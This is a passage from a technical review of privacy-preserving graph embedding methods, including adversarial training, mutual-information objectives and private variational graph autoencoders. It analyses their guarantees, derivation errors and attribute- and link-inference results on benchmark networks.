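The lower ends in the last column come from the exact version of the proof's minimum. The upper end at 0.5 bits corresponds to an embedding that completely exposes half of the people and reveals nothing about the rest. The attacker errs 25 per cent of the time on average, but never about the exposed half.

The route from training to this guarantee depends on four assumptions:

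1. Training finds the optimal solution of the game. Liao and colleagues assume this because the theory of how such games train was still unsettled.
2. The attacker and the task predictor have unlimited capacity, so they can be any functions of the vector.
3. The losses are averages over the whole population, not over a sample of users.
4. The attacker knows nothing about a person's S beyond what the vector contains. Zhao and colleagues state this condition explicitly in their earlier proof of the same bound.

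The inequality depends only on the last of these. It holds for any embedding, well trained or not, provided that H is its true conditional entropy. The other three connect H to what the training produces. In practice, nobody knows H.

Zhao and colleagues couldn't guarantee an optimal attacker, so they substituted the loss of the best one they had found for H. The attackers they tested erred more often than the resulting bounds required. But every attacker's expected loss is at least H, so a weak attacker inflates the bound. If its loss is 0.9 bits when H is 0.5, the formula gives 16 per cent instead of 7, and a better attacker might err only 11 per cent of the time.

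The Wasserstein variant has its own guarantee that an attacker whose output has a slope of at most C errs with probability at least m(1 − C·W₁), where m is the smaller group's share. At W₁ = 0, this bound equals the error of always guessing the more common value, so it is tight there. But it doesn't cover attackers with steeper slopes. For the lines 0.001 apart, a classifier needs a slope of 1,000 to separate them, and at that slope the bound is zero.

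### Film ratings and the rival filters

The main test used Movielens-1M, a million ratings that 6,040 users gave to films. The model treats each rating as a link between a user and a film and predicts the missing ones. The attacker tries to infer users' gender, age group and occupation.

*Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings* (Bose and Hamilton, 2019) proposes a rival method that would let each user ask the system to ignore their gender, their age or both. For each attribute, the method trains a filter, a small neural network that takes in a user's vector and outputs another of the same length. It then averages the outputs of the filters the user has chosen. During training, one simulated attacker per attribute tries to predict that attribute from the average, and each step uses a random set of filters so that any combination should work. On Reddit data with ten attributes,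 combinations left out of training leaked only slightly more than those included, by 0.025 in AUC.

The table gives results for GAL with two graph neural networks, ChebNet and GraphSAGE, and for Liao and colleagues' own run of the filters. The last column is the root-mean-square error of the predicted one-to-five-star ratings in the gender experiment.

| Model | λ | Gender attack, AUC | Age attack, macro-F1 | Occupation attack, macro-F1 | Rating error |
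|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChebNet, no defence | 0 | 0.707 | 0.288 | 0.078 | 0.852 |
| GraphSAGE, no defence | 0 | 0.735 | 0.293 | 0.080 | 0.849 |
| ChebNet, total variation | 0.5 | 0.642 | 0.141 | 0.044 | 0.881 |
| ChebNet, Wasserstein | 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.137 | 0.033 | 0.872 |
| GraphSAGE, total variation | 0.5 | 0.680 | 0.236 | 0.055 | 0.866 |
| GraphSAGE, Wasserstein | 0.5 | 0.715 | 0.226 | 0.050 | 0.893 |
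| Bose and Hamilton's filters | – | 0.678 | 0.188 | 0.051 | 0.874 |
| ChebNet, total variation | 4 | 0.532 | 0.123 | 0.016 | 1.280 |
| ChebNet, Wasserstein | 4 | 0.526 | 0.104 | 0.025 | 1.258 |
| GraphSAGE, total variation | 4 | 0.683 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| GraphSAGE, Wasserstein | 4 | 0.516 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.970 |

These scores probably come from newly trained attackers. GAL's simulated attacker has a learning rate of zero at λ = 0, so it could not have reached 0.707.

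At λ = 0.5, the Wasserstein variant with ChebNet gave the best result, removing about half of the gender attack's margin over chance while increasing the rating error by only 2 per cent. With GraphSAGE, the same variant removed less than a tenth of the margin and increased the rating error by more. So the choice of encoder matters at least as much as the choice of distance.

In Bose and Hamilton's data, the most common of the seven age groups accounts for 37 per cent of users and the most common occupation for 13 per cent. Always guessing the most common class would therefore give a macro-F1 of about 0.08 for age and 0.01 for occupation. At λ = 0.5, every attack still scored well above these baselines.

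At λ = 4, only GraphSAGE with the Wasserstein loss reduced all three attacks to about chance accuracy. Its rating error was 0.970 when hiding gender, 1.080 when hiding age and 1.117 when hiding occupation. Predicting the average rating every time gives an error of about 1.12 on this dataset, so the model that hid occupation did no better than that. Both ChebNet models did worse, with errors above 1.25, and their vectors still leaked some age information.

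The comparison with the filters is less favourable to GAL than the table suggests. Liao and colleagues write that Bose and Hamilton's method doesn't allow tuning of the trade-off, but Bose and Hamilton did vary λ, and their default was 1,000. In their experiments, the filters hid all three attributes at once and cut the gender AUC of newly trained classifiers from 0.712 to 0.511. The rating error rose from 0.865 to 1.01, an increase of 17 per cent, though Bose and Hamilton describe it as roughly 10 per cent. GAL's closest match, GraphSAGE at λ = 4, raised the error by 14 per cent to hide gender alone. On these figures, the two methods may be about equally good, and hiding gender completely with either raises the rating error considerably.

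### When the embedding fails first

CiteSeer is a network of 3,327 papers and 4,552 citations. The model predicts citations, and the attacker tries to infer each paper's subject. Each cell gives the AUC of link prediction, then the macro-F1 of the attack.

| Encoder and variant | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, total variation | 0.867, 0.785 | 0.694, 0.731 | 0.500, 0.652 |
| GCN, Wasserstein | 0.814, 0.644 | 0.623, 0.608 | 0.504, 0.407 |
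| GAT, total variation | 0.896, 0.789 | 0.553, 0.273 | 0.505, 0.168 |
| GAT, Wasserstein | 0.811, 0.656 | 0.519, 0.278 | 0.501, 0.125 |
| ChebNet, total variation | 0.776, 0.735 | 0.678, 0.725 | 0.500, 0.642 |
| ChebNet, Wasserstein | 0.732, 0.661 | 0.614, 0.568 | 0.500, 0.403 |

At the strongest setting, λ = 1.5, every model predicts links no better than chance. The attack also fails with GAT, a graph network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, but an embedding of random numbers would hide the subject equally well. The game always allows such useless embeddings, because an encoder that gives every node the same vector defeats any attacker. Only the task loss penalises them, and here it was too weak to prevent them.

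The graph convolutional network (GCN) with total variation did worse than random vectors would, because it lost all its ability to predict links and the attacker still scored 0.652. Papers mostly cite others in their own subject, so vectors that reveal the subject must contain some information about links. The link predictor had therefore probably collapsed while the vectors stayed informative.

CiteSeer is a hard case because the private attribute is closely related to the links. Bose and Hamilton had the same difficulty with Freebase, a knowledge graph in which the "private" attributes were entity types. Their filters cut the attacks' AUC from 0.97–0.99 to about 0.8, but the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. The CiteSeer results also lack a run at λ = 0, so we can't tell how much protection the milder settings added.

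A larger λ does not always hide more of the sensitive attribute. In WN18RR, a network of related words, the attack that predicts part of speech scored 0.822 without a defence, 0.607 at λ = 1 and 0.705 at λ = 1.5. Link prediction got worse at each step, so raising λ from 1 to 1.5 reduced both privacy and utility.

### Reading S from the neighbours

In a neighbourhood attack, an attacker who knows the graph's links uses a classifier to predict S for a node v from the vector of its neighbour w, instead of v's own. Message passing makes this possible by mixing v's information into w's vector. An n-hop attack uses the vector of a node n links away.

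Hiding each person's S in their own vector may not stop such an attack. In the monophily example, Ben's friends were mostly women, which revealed nothing about his own gender. Suppose his vector contains only one bit, which records this preference. GAL's attacker can then only guess Ben's gender, with a full bit of uncertainty. But the bit makes it likely that his friend Anna is a woman, and an attacker with the corresponding bit for ten of her friends could infer her gender with near certainty.

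Keeping this bit even lowers the task loss, because the bit helps predict Ben's next friend. The guarantee does not apply, since it assumes that the attacker has no information about Anna's gender beyond her own vector.

GAL trains the simulated attacker to predict v's label from the vector of its neighbour w, rather than from v's own vector. For longer distances, searching a large graph for nodes exactly n links away would be too slow, so Liao and colleagues take a random path of n steps that avoids nodes already visited, which needs at most about n² operations. The path can end at a node that is closer than n links by another route, and they attribute the fluctuations in their n-hop results to this.

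They tested these attacks on Movielens-1M, where a user's direct neighbours are films. The one-hop attack therefore infers a user's gender or age from the vector of a film they rated, and when the vectors were undefended, it succeeded to a nontrivial degree. Training on neighbour pairs weakened the attack as λ rose. At low λ, this training was less effective against attacks on the users' own vectors, which suggests that neither kind of training can replace the other. With more hops, the vectors contained less information about the target, and the defence harmed rating predictions less.

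In these tests the attacker bases each guess on one neighbour's vector. Someone who had crawled the network could combine the vectors of every film a user had rated, about 166 on average, as a majority vote does with Anna's friends.

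## A mutual-information objective for hiding labels or links

GAL's guarantee depends on how much uncertainty about S remains once the vectors are known, but its training never measures that uncertainty. *Privacy-Preserving Representation Learning on Graphs* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) made mutual information the training objective. One version of the method tries to keep as much information as possible about the links and as little as possible about a label on each node, and the other does the reverse.

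Wang and colleagues' motivating example is Twitter, where a celebrity may want a public identity but private family ties. They also imagine a malicious user who wants to look normal by hiding their identity and showing their links to ordinary users. They describe their work as the first on privacy-preserving representation learning on graphs, though Li and colleagues had published APGE a year earlier.

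### Keeping information about the links

In the version that hides labels, y_u is the label of node u, A_uv records whether u and v share a link, and the encoder has two aims:

$$\max\; I(A_{uv};\,z_u,z_v) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min\; I(z_u;\,y_u)$$

Wang and colleagues replace each mutual-information term in the objective with a bound that a neural network can estimate. Raising a lower bound raises the minimum that the true value can take, and reducing an upper bound reduces the maximum. But reducing a lower bound can leave the true value unchanged.

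For the links they need a lower bound. Write Z for the pair of vectors, p for the true probability of a link given Z, and q for the link predictor's estimate of it. Then

$$I(A;Z) = H(A) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(A|Z)] + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p(A|Z)\,\|\,q(A|Z)\right] \;\ge\; H(A) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(A|Z)]$$

The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative. H(A) doesn't depend on the encoder, so raising the bound means training the encoder and the link predictor on the usual cross-entropy. The bound gets closer to the true value as the predictor improves.

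### The CLUB upper bound

For the label, Wang and colleagues start from an upper bound that Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, had proposed:

$$I_{\text{CLUB}}(z;y) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z,y)}[\log p(y|z)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(z)p(y)}[\log p(y|z)]$$

The first average is over real pairs, each made of a node's vector and that node's label. The second is over shuffled pairs, in which the label comes from a randomly chosen node. If vectors reveal labels, real pairs get much higher probabilities than shuffled ones, so the difference between the averages is large.

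To see that this is an upper bound, subtract the mutual information. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(y)}\left[\log p(y) - \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\log p(y|z)\right]$$

The remainder can't be negative because p(y) is the average of p(y|z) over all vectors z, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It is zero only if z and y are independent.

The true p(y|z) is unknown, so Cheng and colleagues substitute a classifier q(y|z) and call the result vCLUB. It is no longer always an upper bound. Writing q(z,y) for q(y|z)p(z) and rearranging the definitions gives

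$$I_{\text{vCLUB}} = I(z;y) + \mathrm{KL}\left[p(z)p(y)\,\|\,q(z,y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[p(z,y)\,\|\,q(z,y)\right]$$

vCLUB is an upper bound if the classifier's joint distribution is at least as close to the true one, p(z,y), as to the one in which vectors and labels are independent. If it isn't, vCLUB underestimates the leak, but by less than the classifier's KL divergence from the true probabilities. A good classifier therefore gives either an upper bound or a close estimate.

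### The term that disappears

To meet the condition, Wang and colleagues train the classifier to maximise the average log q(y|z) over real pairs, as Cheng and colleagues do. They then give the encoder this same average to minimise, in place of vCLUB:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(z,y)}[\log q_\psi(y|z)]$$

Here θ stands for the encoder's weights and ψ for the classifier's. This formula drops the average over shuffled pairs. That average depends on the vectors, so it can't be treated as a constant when training the encoder, and Cheng and colleagues' own algorithm keeps both terms.

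What remains, plus the constant H(y), is the same kind of lower bound that Wang and colleagues derived for the links, so the encoder minimises a lower bound on the leak. If the classifier is perfect, the bound equals the leak and the method does what its name suggests. Otherwise the bound is too low, and a weak classifier can make a large leak look small.

The earlier mutual-information example shows the size of the error. Half the population are men and half are women, and each vector indicates the right gender 90 per cent of the time, so the true leak is 0.53 bits. The table gives both quantities in bits for classifiers of different quality.

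| Probability the classifier gives to the gender the vector points to | vCLUB, both terms | First term only, plus H(y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (perfect) | 1.27 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 (ignorant) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 (reversed) | −1.27 | −2.00 |

The full vCLUB is an upper bound on the mutual information only while the classifier's probability is above about 0.72. Even with a perfect classifier the bound is loose, giving 1.27 bits for an attribute that can carry at most 1. Overestimating is the safer error, though, and the truncated version never overestimates.

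The missing term is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the overall label frequencies. It is the uniform-target loss of Tzeng and colleagues, with the real frequencies in place of equal ones. Keeping it would have pushed the classifier towards outputting those frequencies, but would still have rewarded a reliably wrong classifier, since both columns are lowest in the last row.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of bound can matter in practice. They trained a digit classifier on one set of images, applied it to another, and penalised the information its features shared with a code for the image's source. When the images changed from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, minimising three different lower bounds gave accuracies of 83 to 88 per cent, and the two CLUB versions gave 94 and 95. But two other upper bounds gave only 76,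 so being an upper bound isn't enough. These accuracies don't measure how much information about the source remained.

### The same game with a sign error

Without the second term, the method is a game between an encoder and a classifier, as in APGE's purging and in GAL. Xia and colleagues say that this kind of training minimises the information that the vectors share with the sensitive attribute. That is exactly true only against a perfect classifier. Following the derivation, the full objective is

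$$\min_{\theta}\left(\lambda\,\min_{\phi}\,\mathrm{CE}_{\text{link}} - (1-\lambda)\,\min_{\psi}\,\mathrm{CE}_{\text{label}}\right)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and φ stands for the link predictor's weights. At the default, λ = 0.5, it is GAL's objective with equal weight on the task and the attacker.

The final formula in the paper has max over ψ where the second min should be, and the version that hides links has the same error. The pseudocode also updates the private classifier's weights in the direction that increases its loss. If implemented as written, the encoder and the classifier would both be trained to make the classifier wrong, and neither would act as the attacker. The code probably followed the derivation instead, since a classifier trained to be wrong should score far below chance, and none of the reported scores do.

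### Results on three citation networks

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, using GCN, GAT and HGCN as encoders. HGCN is a graph convolutional network that places its vectors in a curved space. In the version that hides labels, the private label is the subject of each paper in the dataset. Each cell gives the score without the defence and then with it, in per cent.

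| Graph and encoder | Subject hidden: subject accuracy | Subject hidden: link AUC | Links hidden: link AUC | Links hidden: subject accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 72.0 → 28.5 | 89.3 → 79.4 | 82.7 → 49.9 | 81.6 → 79.7 |
| Cora, GAT | 71.8 → 21.4 | 93.0 → 84.1 | 77.3 → 50.0 | 81.8 → 81.3 |
| Cora, HGCN | 75.3 → 14.4 | 93.8 → 85.0 | 80.8 → 54.5 | 79.5 → 75.5 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 67.4 → 15.4 | 91.5 → 85.6 | 83.3 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 65.8 |
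| CiteSeer, GAT | 67.0 → 21.4 | 95.0 → 85.4 | 82.1 → 50.0 | 71.0 → 70.7 |
| CiteSeer, HGCN | 67.2 → 18.2 | 94.7 → 86.5 | 79.1 → 49.4 | 68.5 → 64.5 |
| PubMed, GCN | 72.7 → 42.5 | 91.4 → 81.2 | 78.9 → 49.6 | 78.8 → 78.6 |
| PubMed, GAT | 78.5 → 41.8 | 94.4 → 84.7 | 78.5 → 50.0 | 79.2 → 78.5 |
| PubMed, HGCN | 76.6 → 40.7 | 95.2 → 85.4 | 77.1 → 53.2 | 80.0 → 78.5 |

Hiding the subject lowered link AUC by 6 to 10 points. Hiding the links lowered subject accuracy by at most 4 points and brought the link attack close to chance everywhere, which would be a very good trade-off.

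Wang and colleagues compare the subject attack with random guessing, which is right 14.3 per cent of the time on Cora's seven subjects. But the largest subject holds more than a quarter of the papers, so always guessing that subject would score roughly the same as the attack's 28.5 per cent on GCN embeddings. The attack scores lower on the other two encoders.

### Who did the attacking

Wang and colleagues tested the undefended vectors with a new attacker, a classifier trained after the encoder had been trained for its own task. For the defended vectors, they write that the framework learned the vectors, the link predictor and the node classifier "simultaneously", and they describe no classifier trained afterwards. The scores after the arrows therefore come from the simulated attacker. Other researchers later reran the method with new attackers, under the name GAE-MI.

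This attacker was also weak. The node classifier is a single softmax layer, so it can draw only linear boundaries between subjects. It learned from 20 papers per subject, or 140 papers on Cora and 60 of the 19,717 on PubMed. By contrast, Li and colleagues gave their attackers the private labels of 10 to 90 per cent of users.

GAT's link AUC is exactly 50.00 per cent on all three networks, which suggests that the attacker was broken. Cora's test set has about 543 links and as many unlinked pairs, so random scores would typically miss 50 by almost two points. A predictor that gives every pair the same score gets exactly 50.00. In GCN and GAT, the score is the product of one node's vector, a weight matrix and the other node's vector, so a weight matrix of zeros would give every pair a score of zero. The encoder would then get no gradient from the attacker and could learn the subjects without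 interference.

Wang and colleagues also found that the results barely changed with λ, except at 0, where the encoder is trained only to hide the private information, and at 1, where it is trained only for its task. They present this stability as a strength. But if the subject and the links are closely related, a stronger penalty should reduce utility more, and the results would also be flat if the attacker had stopped learning.

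### Guessing links from predicted subjects

A simple attack can test the claim that nobody can infer the links on Cora. Papers mostly cite others in their own subject, and the defended GCN vectors still predict a paper's subject with 79.7 per cent accuracy, so an attacker can predict every paper's subject and guess that two papers are linked if the predictions match.

A test with only two outcomes, match or no match, has an AUC of

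$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac12 + \frac{m_{\text{link}} - m_{\text{random}}}{2}$$

where m is the share of linked or random pairs that match. The calculation takes three steps.

1. Zhou and colleagues report that 81 per cent of Cora's links join papers with the same subject. They also measured an AUC of 0.815 for guessing links from the true subjects. By the formula, about 18 per cent of random pairs must share a subject.
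2. Suppose that the classifier's errors are independent from paper to paper and spread evenly over the six wrong subjects. Two papers with the same subject then get matching predictions with probability 0.797² + 0.203²/6 ≈ 0.64. For two papers with different subjects, the probability is about 0.06.
3. Linked pairs match with probability 0.81 × 0.64 + 0.19 × 0.06 ≈ 0.53, and random pairs with probability 0.18 × 0.64 + 0.82 × 0.06 ≈ 0.16. The AUC is therefore about 0.68.

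The reported 0.499 can't be the score of the best attack on these vectors. The attack above needs no knowledge of the links, only the vectors and the 140 labelled papers that anyone using the vectors for their intended task would have. The same steps give about 0.60 for CiteSeer with GCN, compared with a reported 0.533.

The calculation assumes that the held-out links and the 1,000 test papers are typical of the whole network. It also treats unlinked pairs as random pairs, which is safe because only about one in 700 pairs in Cora is linked.

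The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent, but the conclusion holds without it. Suppose the errors fall where they hurt the attacker most. If linked papers are misclassified as often as others, at most 41 per cent of links have an error at either end, so at least 40 per cent still join two papers with the same predicted subject. If the predicted subjects are about as common as the true ones, random pairs still match 18 per cent of the time, and the AUC is at least 0.61.

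In practice the model's errors seem to help the attacker. Zhou and colleagues scored pairs of nodes by the similarity of an undefended GCN's class probabilities and measured an AUC of 0.712 on Cora. The GCN was right about 76 per cent of the time, and at that accuracy the independent-error formula gives an AUC of only 0.66. Message passing tends to give neighbours the same prediction even when it is wrong, and probabilities carry more information than a single predicted subject.

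Most of this leakage is irreducible, so a defence could lower it only by predicting subjects less well.

Similar arithmetic can't settle the results for hidden subjects. The defended GCN vectors on Cora predict links with an AUC of 0.794, nearly what the true subjects alone would give, so it is suspicious that the attacker found no trace of the subject. But the vectors could partly predict links from how often a paper is cited, which may have little to do with its subject. Only a test with a fresh attacker could show whether the vectors still reveal the subject.

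### From citation topics to people

Anyone can read a paper's subject off its abstract, so it is not private. It is also unusually easy to infer for a stand-in for a sensitive attribute, because both the paper's words and its citations reveal it. These tests can therefore show whether a defence works when the private variable is closely tied to everything useful. They are weak evidence about an attribute like gender at Rochester, which is much less closely tied to direct friendships.

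The link test doesn't carry over to social networks either. The AUC from guessing links by matching labels depends on how much more often linked pairs share a label than random pairs do. In the Friendster sample, about 30 per cent of links joined people in the same class of gender and romantic interest, against about 21 per cent of random pairs, so guessing friendships from everyone's exact class would give an AUC of only about 0.55. A defence that preserved such a label could bring link inference much closer to chance than one that preserved Cora's labels.

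### Penalties in later work

Later researchers still trained against a leak but changed what they released or how they measured the leak. *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing an altered graph instead of vectors, to protect friendships that users have hidden. Hidden links can still affect the embeddings. In the paper's test on Cora with GraphSAGE embeddings, pairs of nodes with a hidden link had an average similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.90 for visible links and 0.50 for unlinked pairs.

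Their method alternates between training a surrogate attacker on the visible links of the current graph and adjusting the graph so that this attacker fails to predict the hidden links. The attacker consists of a graph neural network and a link predictor, and a penalty discourages large changes to the original graph. Wu and colleagues chose a trained attacker because simpler ones capture too little of the graph's structure to give precise signals, the same problem a weak classifier has. Their definition of privacy is stricter than Wang and colleagues' test because it assumes that the attacker trains on the released graph.

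Zhou and colleagues' defence, first published in 2023 and extended in 2026, measures the leak without a classifier. At each layer of the network, it computes a link score for every pair of nodes from the inner product of their hidden vectors. It then penalises the centred kernel alignment (CKA) between these scores and the true links. CKA measures how closely two tables of pairwise similarities agree. Because the defence trains no attacker, it doesn't depend on one keeping up with the encoder. But the penalty covers only attacks that compare vectors by similarity, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a learned link predictor might escape it.

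On Cora with GCN, their defence lowered the AUC for the hidden vectors from 0.766 to 0.706 and for the class probabilities from 0.712 to 0.704, while subject accuracy fell to 73.4 per cent. These reductions are modest, and the resulting AUCs are much closer to the same-subject estimate than Wang and colleagues' 0.50 is. Their own strongest attack, which also uses the papers' features, still scored between 0.80 and 0.89 on the defended model.

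Zhou and colleagues' results for networks in which unlike nodes link to each other have to be read differently, because an AUC below 0.5 can still reveal links. It means that linked nodes have less similar vectors than unlinked ones, and an attacker who knows a few real links can reverse the ranking. On Texas, a network of 183 web pages where only 13 per cent of links join pages of the same class, the defence cut the AUC for inferring links using the hidden vectors from 0.353 to 0.156, which Zhou and colleagues count as a 55.8 per cent reduction in leakage. With the ranking reversed, the AUC rises from 0.647 without the defence to 0.844 with it, so the defended vectors reveal more about the links.

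## Private Variational Graph Autoencoders: splitting the embedding into two parts

A defence needs examples of S to learn what to hide, but many people never tell a network their age or gender. APGE doesn't work on such networks, because its decoder needs every person's private label. *Learning Privacy-Preserving Graph Convolutional Network with Partially Observed Sensitive Attributes* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced DP-GCN for networks in which only some people disclose S. (The DP does not stand for differential privacy.) *Independent Distribution Regularization for Private Graph Embedding* (Hu and Song, 2023) then proposed Private Variational Graph Autoencoders (PVGAE) for the same situation. Both methods split the embedding into a part that collects the information about S and a part that holds the rest, and the owner releases only the second part.

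### Orthogonal codes can still leak

*A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) explains DP-GCN with a social network where men publish their ages and women don't. Friends tend to be similar in age, so the men's ages reveal the ages of the women they are linked to. DP-GCN's first module turns the non-sensitive attributes into two orthogonal codes, one sensitive and one non-sensitive. Its second module trains a graph convolutional network to classify nodes from the non-sensitive code.

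Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, which doesn't make them independent. Suppose the codes have two numbers each:

| | Sensitive code | Released code | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Men | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 |

The codes are at right angles for every person, yet the sign of the released code's second number gives the person's gender.

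Orthogonality can also apply across people, meaning that each column of sensitive numbers has a zero inner product with each column of released numbers. Suppose students in three equally common class years have sensitive codes of −1, 0 and 1, and released codes of 1, 0 and 1. The products add up to −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, and the two codes are uncorrelated, but everyone with a released code of 0 is in the middle year.

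Hu and Song make the same criticism of DP-GCN, that orthogonal codes need not be independent. Their remedy relies on a special property of joint normal distributions, that two numbers with zero correlation are independent.

### Two encoders on one network

PVGAE combines two variational graph autoencoders. In each of 500 training rounds, it does the following:

1. A shared graph neural network turns the links and the non-sensitive features into a preliminary vector for each person. H denotes the matrix of these vectors.
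2. The sensitive encoder turns H into a code Z_s, with a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate. A decoder predicts S from Z_s for the people who disclosed it. This update changes the sensitive encoder but leaves the shared network alone, so the search for S doesn't train H to carry more of it.
3. The non-sensitive encoder turns the same H into a code Z_x of 32 numbers, and a second decoder rebuilds the links from it. This update changes the non-sensitive encoder and the shared network.

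The loss in the third step is

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(A|Z_x)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left[q(Z_x|H)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[q\!\left(\tfrac{Z_x+Z_s}{\sqrt2}\Big|H\right)\Big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right]$$

The first two terms are the ordinary loss of a variational graph autoencoder. The third is the independence penalty, weighted by β. The owner publishes Z_x and keeps Z_s private.

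PVGAE has no simulated attacker, so it avoids the unstable training that Hu and Song see in adversarial methods. It still depends on how well another network learns S, because the penalty compares Z_x with the sensitive code and never with S itself. For any three variables,

$$I(S;Z_x) \le I(Z_s;Z_x) + H(S|Z_s)$$

Even if the two codes are independent, the released one may contain any information about the sensitive attribute that the sensitive encoder failed to capture. If Z_s predicts an evenly split attribute correctly 90 per cent of the time, the released code can leak up to 0.47 bits about it. A weak sensitive encoder therefore undermines the protection much as a weak simulated attacker does.

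### From mutual information to a sum

Hu and Song start from two normally distributed numbers with correlation ρ, whose mutual information is

$$I(Z_x;Z_s) = -\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

This gives 0.14 nats at ρ = 0.5 and 0.83 nats at ρ = 0.9. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The mutual information is zero exactly when ρ is zero, so removing the correlation removes the leak.

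They then replace the correlation with the distribution of the two codes' sum, which is easier to penalise. If both codes are standard normal with correlation ρ, their sum divided by √2 has variance 1 + ρ, which equals 1 only if the codes are uncorrelated. Pushing the scaled sum towards a standard normal should therefore push ρ towards zero.

The paper prints the variance of the sum as σ_x² + σ_s² − 2ρσ_xσ_s, which is the variance of the difference. The last term should have a plus sign. The error doesn't move the minimum, since either version is a standard normal only at ρ = 0, but it reverses which correlations the penalty punishes more. With the correct sign, the penalty for one coordinate is ½(ρ − ln(1 + ρ)):

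| Correlation between the codes | Mutual information (nats) | Penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.15 |

The penalty on positive correlations is very small. If the released code copied the sensitive code exactly, it would reveal everything in Z_s, but the penalty would be only 0.15 nats per coordinate. Hu and Song are right that the penalty and the mutual information reach their minimum at the same point, but away from that point the penalty is a poor measure of the leak. An owner would need a large β to penalise an exact copy heavily.

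### The same penalty for one person

That derivation treats the codes as random across the whole population. In the printed loss, however, the penalty is conditional on H, like the ordinary KL term, so it applies to each person's own distribution. A variational autoencoder draws the noise in the two codes separately, so once H is fixed, the codes are independent and there is no correlation to penalise.

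What remains is a condition on each person's means and variances. If both codes have a standard deviation of 1, the penalty for one coordinate is

$$\tfrac14(\mu_x+\mu_s)^2$$

This is zero when μ_x = −μ_s, so the encoder can make it zero by releasing the sensitive code with its sign reversed. An attacker with some labels could infer the sensitive attribute from the reversed code as easily as from the original.

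Training would even favour this arrangement. The ordinary KL term adds ½μ_x² to the loss, so if the sensitive code stays fixed and the links have no influence, the loss is lowest at

$$\mu_x = -\frac{\beta}{\beta+2}\,\mu_s$$

Suppose S has two equally common values, and the sensitive encoder gives them means of 2 and −2. An attacker who sees one released number, drawn with a standard deviation of 1, would then do better as the supposed protection gets stronger:

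| β | Released mean when the sensitive mean is 2 | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 54% |
| 1 | −0.67 | 75% |
| 10 | −1.67 | 95% |
| 100 | −1.96 | 98% |

The link loss wouldn't prevent this. Reversing the sign of every vector leaves the inner products unchanged, so where friends share S, a reversed copy of the sensitive code helps rebuild the links as much as the original.

In Hu and Song's experiments, attacks became less accurate as β rose. There are at least two possible explanations. Their program may calculate the mean and variance of the sum across all people, which the derivation requires but the printed formula doesn't. Or it may follow the printed formula, in which case the penalty also trains the shared network, which can lower the penalty by removing traces of S from H, weakening both codes. The paper describes no calculation across people, and the accuracies alone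 can't distinguish the two explanations. They are evidence that the program hides something, but they don't confirm the derivation.

Calculating the penalty across people would rule out the reversed copy, because the sum would then be zero for everyone and its variance would be far from 1. It would leave another gap. Hu and Song derive the penalty for single numbers, whereas their codes have 32 coordinates. Take a sensitive code (s₁, s₂) whose two numbers are independent and standard normal, and release (−s₂, s₁), which is the same code after a quarter turn. The scaled sum is

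$$\left(\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2},\;\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

These two numbers are again independent and standard normal, so the penalty is exactly zero even though the released code contains everything in the sensitive one. A rotation also preserves inner products, so the link loss does not penalise it. Adding the codes tests only some of the ways they can depend on each other. A complete test for normal codes would check the correlation between every coordinate of one and every coordinate of the other.

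### Results on three networks

Hu and Song used the Yale and Rochester networks, with the same private attributes as Li and colleagues, and a graph of 30,000 credit-card customers linked by similar spending and payment patterns. For the customers, the private attribute was marital status and the useful one was whether they would default on a payment. They simulated attacks by training new classifiers on the finished vectors. The table gives AUC for link prediction and accuracy for everything else.

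| | No defence | DP-GCN | PVGAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale: links | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.841 |
| Yale: status | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.840 |
| Yale: attack on class year | 0.858 | 0.686 | 0.665 |
| Rochester: links | 0.929 | 0.907 | 0.916 |
| Rochester: class year | 0.882 | 0.811 | 0.828 |
| Rochester: attack on gender | 0.690 | 0.592 | 0.566 |
| Credit: default | 0.795 | 0.772 | 0.784 |
| Credit: attack on marital status | 0.666 | 0.634 | 0.623 |

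On the Yale network, PVGAE lowered the attack's accuracy by 19 points and performance on each useful task by about five, but class year was still easy to infer. Li and colleagues' attack on class year was right 57 per cent of the time against APGE, and a trained classifier seldom does much worse than always guessing the most common value. Always guessing the most common year is therefore unlikely to be right much more than 57 per cent of the time, and the attack on PVGAE probably beat that by close to ten points or more.

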